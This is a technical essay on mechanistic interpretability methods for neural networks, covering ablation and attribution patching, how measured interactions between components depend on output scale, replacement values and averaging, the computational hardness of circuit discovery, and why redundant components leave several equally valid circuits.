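The run counts don't include the runs used to search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three ablation rates. If each combination uses fresh runs, the search takes 1,800 runs, more than the single ablations need.

They say that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose, but the table gives some reason to doubt this. Greedy search accounts for the heads already removed, and on every task, removing the heads it selected did more damage than removing the top five heads ranked individually, by 3 to 28 points. Some of that gap could be noise, especially for swearing, which they tested with only 12 prompts.

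They also compared their method with ProxySPEX on the maths task:

| Method | Heads searched | Runs | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

The comparison is unfair to both methods. Bair and colleagues limited ProxySPEX to layers 14–16, which contain the two heads responsible for most of the damage, L16H21 and L15H13, while compressed sensing had to find them among all 1,024 heads. But they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original budget because of limited compute. Even the smallest budget in the main ProxySPEX experiments, 2n log₂ n, would have been about 1,260 runs for the 96 heads in those layers.

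The difference between the methods is also much smaller than the variation in the results. Elsewhere in the same paper, compressed sensing with 300 runs lowers GSM8K accuracy by an average of 52.4 points, 11 more than in this comparison. These results suggest that a linear model can find a few very important heads with a small number of runs. Because the test uses only the top five heads, it doesn't measure whether ProxySPEX describes interactions correctly.

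A large drop from removing five heads doesn't show that their effects add up or that the five can do the task on their own. Bair and colleagues found that performance was poor when they kept only the task-specific heads. The method also doesn't reliably identify the rest of the ranking. With 300 runs, it recovered on average 53% of the five heads that single ablations ranked highest, and 27% of the top ten.

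Sparse ablation is more likely to miss backups than other components. For GSM8K, each of the 100 runs ablated about 2% of the heads. A particular pair of heads had a 0.04% chance of being ablated together in a given run, so more than 95% of pairs were probably never tested. In the ProxySPEX study, by contrast, both members of a pair were absent in about 1,250 of the 5,000 runs. Ablating only a few heads at a time keeps the model close to its normal state, but it rarely shows what happens when two heads that can substitute for each other are both ablated.

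### Attribution patching

Gradients can replace most of the runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of a patch from the slope of the output measure:

effect of patching i ≈ (change in i's activation) · (gradient of the output with respect to i)

Two forward passes provide the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for all components. Nanda estimated that this is about 30,000 times faster than separately patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. In experiments on IOI, the estimated patching effects were good for individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, where patches make larger changes.

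A linear estimate of a joint patch is the sum of the single estimates, so the estimated interaction between two components is always zero. Nanda therefore considered the method poorly suited to studying how several patched components work together. Interactions can also distort the single estimates. In the earlier example Ψ(x) = x², the slope is 4 at the clean point (x = 2) and 0 at the corrupted point. Attribution patching therefore gives a noising score of 4 and a denoising score of 0, while the true scores are 3 and 1. The gap between the estimates is 4, twice the true INT, because it also includes the component's own curvature.

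Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and they corrected both in a variant called AtP*:

- **Saturation.** If an attention head gives one token almost all its weight, small changes in the query or key have little effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the weight is 0.999 and a patch lowers the token's score by 10. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.01, but it actually falls by 0.96. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. This costs less than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys.
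- **Cancellation.** A component may affect the output directly and also through later layers that push the other way. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the total is 0.2, but a 20% overestimate of the indirect effect reduces the estimated total to 0.04. AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute estimates. For a model with L layers, this takes up to L extra backward passes.

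The correction for cancellation is relevant to backups because a backup in a later layer can offset the effect of patching an earlier head. In one test on MLP neurons, two of the three worst omissions it fixed were neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. But AtP* still gives one score per component and doesn't identify which later component compensates.

### Second-order terms

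The next term in the approximation uses second derivatives. If δᵢ and δⱼ are the changes in two activations and Hᵢⱼ is the matching block of the Hessian H, their joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects by about δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ. The same kind of curvature term determines INT. The full Hessian is far too large to compute, but a program can calculate its product with a chosen vector without building the matrix.

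*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects attribution patching with a Hessian-vector product, Hδ, where δ is the combined change in all components. Computing Hδ takes two backward passes per prompt, and each component's correction comes from its own part of the result. The alternative, integrated gradients for each head, moves one head's activation from clean to corrupted in S steps and adds up the slopes. It recovers the head's exact noising effect, but for 1,024 heads it takes 1,024 × S forward and backward passes.

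Component i's part of Hδ combines its own curvature with its interactions with all the other components, so it doesn't isolate the interaction with any one of them. An experimenter could separate these interactions by computing one product per component, with only that component's activation changed. For 1,024 heads, this would take about 2,048 backward passes per prompt and give a second-order estimate of all 523,776 pairwise interactions.

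These estimates would still miss many backups. The toy OR gate outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is flat around the clean input x = 2, so its derivatives of every order are zero there. Averaging gradients along the whole path from the clean input to the corrupted one does detect the gate, and one version of this method, EAP-IG, needs only S forward and backward passes for the entire model. But EAP-IG gives each head a score of 0.5 in both the OR and AND gates, so confirming a backup still requires a run with both components ablated.

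## Interactions created or hidden by the way they are measured

Even when both components in a pair are ablated together, their interaction score depends on the scale of the output measure, the activations that replace the ablated ones, and the prompts the experimenter averages over. Changing any of these can make an interaction appear, vanish or switch sign without any change to the network.

### The output scale

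Suppose two components each add 2 to the right answer's logit, which starts at 0, and the only competing token keeps a logit of 0. The logit is 0, 2 or 4 with neither, one or both components, so the effects add up and the interaction is 0. The probability of the right answer is 0.500, 0.881 or 0.982, which gives

0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.280

The components look redundant only because probability levels off near 1. The starting point matters too. These are the interactions for the same two components from other starting logits:

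| Starting logit | Logit | Probability | Log probability | Right (1) or wrong (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | +0.241 | −0.735 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.241 | −0.735 | −1 |
| +1 | 0 | −0.181 | −0.223 | 0 |

Scoring answers as right or wrong makes the additive pair look like an exact AND in the first row and an exact OR in the second. Scoring them by log probability makes the pair look redundant in every row.

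Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative of log probability and has the same problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each feature's contribution into a part along one dominant direction and a part at right angles to it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the two parts separately raises the loss by 0.686 and 1.545, summed over the top 50 features. The total, 2.231, is more than the 1.992 increase from removing the whole features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the parts sum to less than the whole (0.727 against 0.825). The paper notes that the effects need not add because cross-entropy is nonlinear. The layers between the features and the loss are also nonlinear, so we can't tell from these figures how much of either gap comes from the loss scale.

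Epidemiologists have also long debated which scale to use when measuring interactions. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people with neither of two exposures, 3% of those with one and 9% of those with both. Each exposure triples the risk whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale. On an additive scale, the interaction is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = +4 percentage points. The additive scale suits a health service that wants to prevent as many cases as possible, because removing one exposure prevents 6 cases per 100 people who have both but only 2 per 100 who have one. The multiplicative scale suits the hypothesis that each exposure changes the risk by a constant factor. Geneticists face the same choice when two mutations each halve an organism's growth rate and together reduce it to a quarter.

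The logit difference is usually the best metric for studying mechanisms in a transformer because it is mostly linear in the residual stream. Probability better measures how often a model will produce an answer, and accuracy may be the relevant metric for pruning.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference towards 0. Two such patches would look like an OR, although neither restores anything. For example, if the logit difference is −3 before patching and 0 after either patch alone or both together, the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 − 3 = −3.

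Some interactions keep their sign under any increasing function f of the output. An exact AND has an interaction of f(1) − f(0), which is always positive, and an exact OR has f(0) − f(1), which is always negative. A backup that restores 70% of the main component's effect also keeps its negative sign, because its interaction is f(0) − f(0.7). But if each component improves the output both with and without the other, some increasing f makes the interaction exactly zero, and statisticians call such an interaction removable.

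### The replacement value

The earlier toy gates, max(0, x − 1) for AND and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, show how much the replacement activation matters. Both heads output 1 on the prompt under study, so x is 2. Suppose each head outputs 0 on half the reference prompts and 1 on the other half. The interactions are then:

| Replacement | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +1 | −1 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0 | 0 |
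| Resampled, a separate prompt for each head | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Resampled, one prompt for both heads, which always match | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Mean ablation hides the interaction in both gates because it leaves each ablated head at half its usual output. In the AND gate, this makes the heads' effects look additive. In the OR gate, the two halves sum to 1, which keeps the gate fully on, so even ablating both heads has no effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists other ablation options, including a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss. Each option defines a different value function.

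In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all these replacements on one scale. They pair true statements with false ones and study the neurons that carry the model's verdict. A neuron's dose is +1 at its normal activation, −1 at its activation on the paired statement, and 0 halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, replacing it with the mean, 2, gives a dose of 0 on both. Replacing it with zero reverses the signal on the true statement (a dose of −2) but strengthens it on the false one (a dose of +2).

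In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of 68 of 81 downstream directions changed roughly in a straight line with the dose:

contribution = own part + γ × dose

γ was negative for 52 of the 68. These "counterweights" oppose the verdict neurons even in normal runs, and oppose them less as the signal fades. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair occurs because this existing opposition weakens, not because a backup switches on.

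If the linear relationship holds, the interaction between a verdict neuron and a counterweight is γ × (1 − dose). Setting the neuron to its midpoint gives γ, while swapping in its activation from the paired statement gives 2γ, so two experiments on the same network could report interactions that differ by a factor of two. The linearity comes partly from the design, which sets the neuron to mirrored doses on the two statements. This makes the difference between its two activations proportional to the dose, and any unit that responds smoothly will pass on a roughly proportional difference. It is more informative that the contributions didn't stay flat until some threshold, as they would if a backup switched on.

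Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested how much such choices affect the measured faithfulness of the published IOI circuit. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower faithfulness than replacing them with means. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised median faithfulness well above 100% when the ablation took the circuit's token positions into account. Using more sentences to compute the means also raised faithfulness. They did not measure interactions, but the same choices could affect those too, because faithfulness is computed from v(S) and interactions are differences between such values.

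They also studied a compiled network that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only each token's position, which is the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, but resampling leaves it intact and so makes the edge appear unnecessary. Three discovery methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the definition of "correct" used the same kind of ablation as the methods.

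How an experimenter corrupts the prompt can have a similar effect. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together gave a sharper peak than summing the single-layer effects, which looks like synergy. The peak was two to five times as high when they corrupted the prompt with random noise as when they swapped in another subject.

### States the network never meets

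Combining activations from different runs can produce a state that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two-dimensional activations that fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle at √2 times the radius. The paper proves that patching coordinates exhaustively will leave the region that natural activations fill unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. By the same reasoning, combining k coordinates from different points in a k-dimensional ball can give a point at √k times the radius, so patching more coordinates together can move activations further outside the natural region.

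Combining activations from different prompts can create an interaction that doesn't occur in normal runs. Suppose components A and B are each either 0 or 1, but never both 1 on the same prompt, and a later neuron computes max(0, A + B − 1). The neuron is always 0 in normal runs. If an experimenter patches in A = 1 from one prompt and B = 1 from another, the neuron becomes 1 and the measured interaction is +1.

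Grant and colleagues call this kind of route a hidden pathway. In their example, adding the average difference between two classes to an activation changes the predicted class as intended, but for one input the change happens only through a neuron that is inactive on all natural inputs. A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods shifted activations away from their natural distribution. However, their examples of harm come from small constructed networks, so it is unclear how often hidden pathways affect results in language models.

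Some evidence comes from real models. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name in IOI prompts, duplicate token head 0.10 appeared to harm performance on some measures, although it normally helps, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removing 50 features together from Qwen-2.5-7B produced numbers too large for float16, so the experiment had to switch to a format with a wider range.

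Aghilar and colleagues reject the objection that unnatural states make such measurements meaningless. They define their value function as the model's loss under the intervention, so the model's response to an unusual state is part of what they set out to measure. These measurements show what the network would do under the intervention, but a claim about how it normally works needs further evidence.

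*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, includes a check for unnatural activations. It fits a normal distribution to each component's activations and flags a patched activation if it lies more than 2 units from the mean, with distance scaled by the spread in each direction. This threshold is too low for high-dimensional activations. If a 64-dimensional head output follows the fitted distribution, an ordinary activation lies about √64 = 8 units from the mean. The check also examines one component at a time, so it can't detect the problem with A and B, whose activations are each typical individually.

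### Averaging over prompts

Suppose two components, A and B, form an AND on half the prompts and an OR on the other half. The average values are 0 with neither, 0.5 with either one alone and 1 with both, the same as for an additive pair. The averages are also the same if A alone determines the value on half the prompts and B alone determines it on the rest. In the first case, opposite interactions cancel, while in the second, no prompt has an interaction or uses both components.

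Dividing each prompt's interaction by that prompt's full logit difference before averaging can change the sign of the average. For example, if one prompt has a full logit difference of 4 and an interaction of +1, and another has a full logit difference of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.5, the average interaction is +0.25. After the division, the interactions are +0.25 and −1, which average −0.375.

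Miller and colleagues found that this order of operations also affects faithfulness scores. The IOI circuit scored much higher when they calculated the percentage for each prompt before averaging, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. The circuit was also more faithful when the subject's name came first rather than second. Because the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, averaging its interactions could also hide differences between prompts.

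### Noise

A single-component effect is the difference between two averages. A pairwise interaction combines four averages, and a k-way interaction combines 2ᵏ. If each average comes from n separate prompts and the output has standard deviation σ across prompts, the estimated interaction has variance 2ᵏσ²/n.

Running every coalition on the same prompts removes much of this noise, because an easy prompt tends to score highly in all of them. If the outputs of any two coalitions have correlation ρ, the variance falls to 2ᵏ(1 − ρ)σ²/n. With σ = 2 logits, n = 100 and ρ = 0.95, the standard errors are:

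| Quantity | Averages combined | Separate prompts | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one component | 2 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Pairwise interaction | 4 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Three-way interaction | 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Five-way interaction | 32 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Ten-way interaction | 1,024 | 6.40 | 1.43 |

The strongest interaction between an S-inhibition head and an induction head in the IOI study was about 0.5 logits. An effect this size would be clear if every patching condition were run on the same prompts, but barely distinguishable from zero if each were run on different ones. Also using the same random replacement values across conditions can help further, but not for every function, as the XOR test showed.

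Testing many pairs can also produce large apparent interactions by chance. With a standard error of 0.09, the largest measured interaction among the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would be about 0.36, or four standard errors, even if no pair interacted. Rounding can add more error. In the bfloat16 format, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so each logit in that range can be off by about 0.06. A pairwise interaction in the logit difference combines eight logits, so the worst-case error on a single prompt is 0.5.

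### Checking where an interaction comes from

Several checks help to separate an interaction in the network from one in the measurement:

- Compare the four values before subtracting them. If removing either component lowers the output in both contexts, the interaction is removable, and its sign depends on the scale.
- Repeat the runs with another replacement value, and with replacements partway between the original and the new activation. An interaction that appears only outside the natural range is weak evidence about normal operation.
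- Ablate random groups of the same size from the same layers. If they interact just as strongly, the cause may be general damage.
- Plot the interaction for individual prompts and separate them by template, then measure the strongest pairs again on new prompts.
- Record component B's own output with A intact and with A ablated. If B compensates for A, its output should change, and holding it at its original value should remove the compensation. If its output stays the same, the interaction arises further downstream or in the output scale, and recalculating it from the logits will show whether the conversion to probabilities was responsible.

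## Computational hardness and non-unique explanations

Even if an experimenter could measure v(S) for any coalition without noise or the distortions just described, finding the right set of components could take too long, and several sets could fit the measurements equally well. More computing power would help only with the first problem.

### Which searches are hard

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) formulates questions about circuits as formal problems and works out how the effort of solving them grows with network size. It covers multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as components. A circuit is sufficient if it gives exactly the model's output when all other neurons are removed. Each question has a local version for known inputs and a global version for every possible input.

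Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows like a fixed power of the instance's size n, such as n². Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. The other hard classes in the table are no easier.

| Question about a network | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
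| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons carry one input's output over to other inputs? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
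| Which circuit is sufficient and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Tractable | Open |

Limiting the size of the circuit or the depth of the network doesn't remove the difficulty. Trying every set of k neurons out of n takes roughly nᵏ runs. A better algorithm's running time would be a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor that may grow steeply but depends only on k. Adolfi and colleagues show that such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist for finding sufficient circuits, even if the depth, the largest weight and the number of inputs and outputs are also small.

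Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one doesn't generally help either. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm. These results don't by themselves rule out an algorithm that always stays within, say, twice the smallest size.

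Testing redundancy only within a small group of components makes the problem easier, because the number of subsets to test grows steeply with the size of the group but does not depend on the size of the network. The three name movers and eight backups of the IOI circuit have 2,048 subsets, few enough to ablate them all. Limiting the search to known inputs also helps. The local searches for sufficient, ablated and patched sets translate efficiently into the Boolean satisfiability problem, for which good solvers exist. The global search for a sufficient circuit belongs to a harder class and probably has no such translation.

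The last restriction is to settle for a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. If all the components are added one by one, in any order, to an empty circuit, some addition must turn failure into success, because the empty circuit fails and the full network works. A binary search finds such an addition in about ten tests for 1,024 components. But the other components in the resulting circuit may all be superfluous.

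### What worst-case hardness implies

A hardness proof constructs networks that encode a problem known to be difficult, so an algorithm that was fast on every network would also solve that problem quickly. Training may not produce such networks. If the components' effects are additive, for example, ranking them by their individual scores is enough to find the best set of any given size. Hardness also describes how the computation grows with the number of components, so an exhaustive search can still be feasible when there are few of them, as with ten heads, which have only 1,024 subsets.

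The proofs imply that no fast method can return the smallest circuit for every network, unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, which most computer scientists doubt. A fast method that succeeds on trained networks must therefore rely on some property of those networks, and its results are only as trustworthy as the assumption that the networks have that property. The formal problems are also stricter than ordinary practice, because they require the circuit to match the model's output exactly, whereas the published IOI circuit reproduces 87% of a logit difference. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate output matches for future work.

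ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains why its circuits contain unnecessary edges and vary between settings. They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes these problems easier, but think the evidence so far is against it.

Much of that evidence consists of heuristics that give inconsistent results, but redundancy could also cause this inconsistency. In a network with many valid circuits, a search can easily find one, but it can find a different one each time. Redundancy may therefore make the search easier but its result less informative.

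### When removing components one by one is enough

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a toy network to distinguish four notions of minimality. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. One component outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and one always outputs 0. The network takes the XOR of all six, so the duplicates cancel and the output is x₂.

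Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 compute x₂ correctly on every input. This is how many of them meet each definition:

| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 |

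Greedy removal deletes only the component that outputs 0 and keeps the other five, whatever order it follows. Removing one copy of x₁ makes the output wrong because the other copy is no longer cancelled, although removing both keeps the output correct. The five remaining components are therefore a local minimum, while the smallest circuit contains only the component that outputs x₂.

Greedy removal can't get stuck in this way if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy removal then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit, after one test per component. Faithfulness is monotonic for OR and AND groups, but it may not be when components have opposing effects. It isn't monotonic for the IOI circuit, where removing more edges sometimes makes faithfulness rise again.

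Hadad and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees monotonicity. The circuit must match the model on every input in a region, even when the other components are set to any activations that inputs in a second region, at least as large, can produce. Combining some activations from one input with some from another must also give a state that an input in the second region produces. Real networks rarely satisfy this second requirement exactly, because the activations of an early layer determine those of the next.

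Even with monotonicity, a subset-minimal circuit need not be the smallest. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. If a behaviour needs A and either B or B′, its minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B, B′}. The smallest sets that include a member of each are {A, B} and {A, B′}, and these are the smallest circuits. The blocking set {B, B′} also shows that B and B′ can substitute for each other, which neither circuit shows alone.

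The algorithm tests small groups first and computes a lower bound on circuit size from the blocking sets it has found. In the experiments, it tested groups of up to three components. Some greedy circuits matched the bound, which proves they were as small as possible. The search would have missed a group of four interchangeable components, because the behaviour is blocked only when all four are removed.

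To prove faithfulness over a continuous region, Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, then checks whether any input in the region makes their logits differ by more than a set tolerance. They compared greedy searches that used this proof with searches that tested only sampled inputs, averaging over 100 batches:

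| Images | Components | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proven | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | Filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

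The sampled searches took less than a second. Between half and nine-tenths of the circuits they found failed somewhere in the region, and adding one to three components on average prevented this. But the models were image classifiers from the verification literature, with circuits of at most a few dozen components. Proving faithfulness over a range of replacement activations took 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, for circuits of about 66 filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

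### Why redundancy leaves more than one answer

A circuit that is proven minimal may not be unique. In the example with A and either B or B′, {A, B} and {A, B′} are minimal circuits of the same size and are equally faithful on every input. Further patching can't distinguish them, because all eight values of v(S) are already known and stay the same when B and B′ are swapped.

Each redundant pair doubles the number of minimal circuits. Suppose a behaviour needs ten components that have no substitute, plus one member from each of ten interchangeable pairs. It then has 1,024 minimal circuits of 20 components each. Two of these chosen at random share, on average, 15 of the 25 components that appear in either. A researcher could mistake this 60% overlap for evidence of two partly different mechanisms, although both circuits come from a single arrangement of components.

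Non-uniqueness also affects what the components mean. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every valid explanation. They tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and also proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Networks had several circuits that made no errors, single circuits had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

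A circuit that computes XOR can have several interpretations. Suppose one hidden neuron is on if either input is 1 (OR), another is on only if both are (AND), and the output is 1 when the first is on and the second is off. A researcher who treats "off" as the meaningful state of the second neuron will call it NAND (not both) instead of AND and describe the output as "OR and NAND". Making this choice separately for each hidden neuron gives four descriptions of this circuit, or 2ʰ for a circuit with h such neurons.

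These four descriptions are translations of one another, so choosing between them does no harm. Two different algorithms that match the same network are a more serious problem, because they may predict different results for an untested intervention.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether differences between circuits in larger models reflect different computations. The main task is to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The model sees A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again, and should predict D. The experiment varies only how common the tokens are in the training data. It uses four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three fresh samples of each, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Running ACDC on every combination gave 75 circuits.

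The circuits differed considerably, even within a band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three circuits from the same band. Across models, average overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within a band and from 0.37 to 0.76 between bands. Token frequency therefore added little to the variation from repeating the search on a new sample.

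The experiment tested whether the differences mattered by adding edges found in only one band to a core of edges found in all five conditions. The added edges raised accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. In a second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, the edges also differed but transferred broadly.

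Removing any one of the 75 copying circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. If the model had contained separate complete circuits for copying, removing one should sometimes have left another intact. The result fits a shared core combined with interchangeable edges, such as A with either B or B′. The removal test reveals little about such alternatives, since each circuit passed while leaving out edges that other circuits used.

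To check that its tests could detect a real difference, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt set whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. The tests did detect the difference in the six models where ablation had confirmed separate routes. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

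But this control tests an easier case than the one it is meant to validate. The two rules require different answers, so a circuit for one should fail on the other. Two different mechanisms that both copied correctly would transfer perfectly and look like the same mechanism. Successful transfer shows that the circuits do the same job, but not that they do it in the same way.

Another test replaced the residual stream at the final token with that of a prompt from another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the model's answer changed to match the replacement at least 94% of the time. This figure comes from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream probably already contains the answer, so the test provides little evidence about how earlier layers compute it.

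The composition of the core is better evidence for a common mechanism. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the token to be copied, as induction heads do. Most of the band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three repeated searches. Together with the transfer results, these findings make specialised mechanisms for rare and common tokens unlikely, though the transfer test would not detect advantages below about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

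The way circuits are tested can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Testing the core this way raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, so even an incomplete circuit could appear nearly faithful.

### Circuits that survive changes to the data

If the choice of edges depends on the sample, one option is to keep only those that the search selects consistently. Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a guarantee that works with any discovery method:

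1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p and run the discovery method on the remainder. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Include a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ of them.
3. Abstain on all other components, which also leaves them out of the final circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude a component stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

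r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With the usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a single changed example. Covering five changes at the same threshold would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run. This is workable with large datasets, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes. Saving and reusing intermediate results keeps the total computation to about 2.4 times that of one ordinary search. The method can therefore be used on much larger models than the verifiers used by Hadad and colleagues can handle, but it guarantees stability rather than faithfulness.

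In GPT-2 small, certified circuits reached perfect accuracy on IOI with 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30.0% for ordinary circuits from EAP-IG. On the greater-than task, certified circuits needed 1.0% of the edges and ordinary circuits needed 4.0%. On altered prompts for a harder version of IOI, certified circuits raised the best accuracy from 85% to 91%. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best configuration, which favours their method somewhat.

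The largest gains came from images and are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits in the classifier ResNet-101 scored 94%, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model, so the certified circuits are not reproducing the model's behaviour. Anani and colleagues also test the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%.

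Redundancy can also make the voting procedure fail. If small changes in the data decide whether a search keeps B or B′, each appears in about half the circuits. The method then abstains on both, and the final circuit lacks a part the behaviour needs. If the search always tests B′ first and discards it, B appears every time and is certified. The certificate shows that the choice of B is stable, but the choice may still be arbitrary, since B is no more necessary than B′.

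*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the edges that most runs select. If each of an odd number of runs keeps exactly one of two alternative edges, this rule always retains one of them. With three equally likely alternatives and five runs, there is a 37% chance that none appears in a majority of runs and the rule drops all three.

### Choosing among valid circuits

When an explanation is not unique, one option is to report the whole family of valid circuits. This is feasible when the family has a short description. For example, "A, and either B or B′" covers two circuits, and a list of ten interchangeable pairs covers 1,024. For an unstructured network, even counting the circuits is intractable. Repeated searches give a sample from the family, but a search that removes components in a fixed order may keep returning the same circuit.

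Another reply is to add requirements beyond faithfulness. The completeness test rules out both {A, B} and {A, B′}, so only the circuit with all three components passes. This resolves the ambiguity from backups, although it doesn't settle how to interpret each component. Preferring the smallest circuit is another such requirement, but a poor one for studying redundancy.

The most practical reply is to judge a circuit by its purpose, as Adolfi and colleagues do when they match each type of circuit to its uses. {A, B} and {A, B′} are equally good for running a task with fewer components, so their non-uniqueness doesn't matter there. To disable the behaviour, the experimenter needs a blocking set, either A alone or B and B′ together. Neither purpose supports calling one of the smaller circuits *the* mechanism.

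v(S) alone can't establish how the model normally produces its answer. B and B′ are perfect substitutes in every coalition, but B may account for the whole effect in ordinary runs while B′ is inactive. Recording their activations in unmodified runs would distinguish the two.
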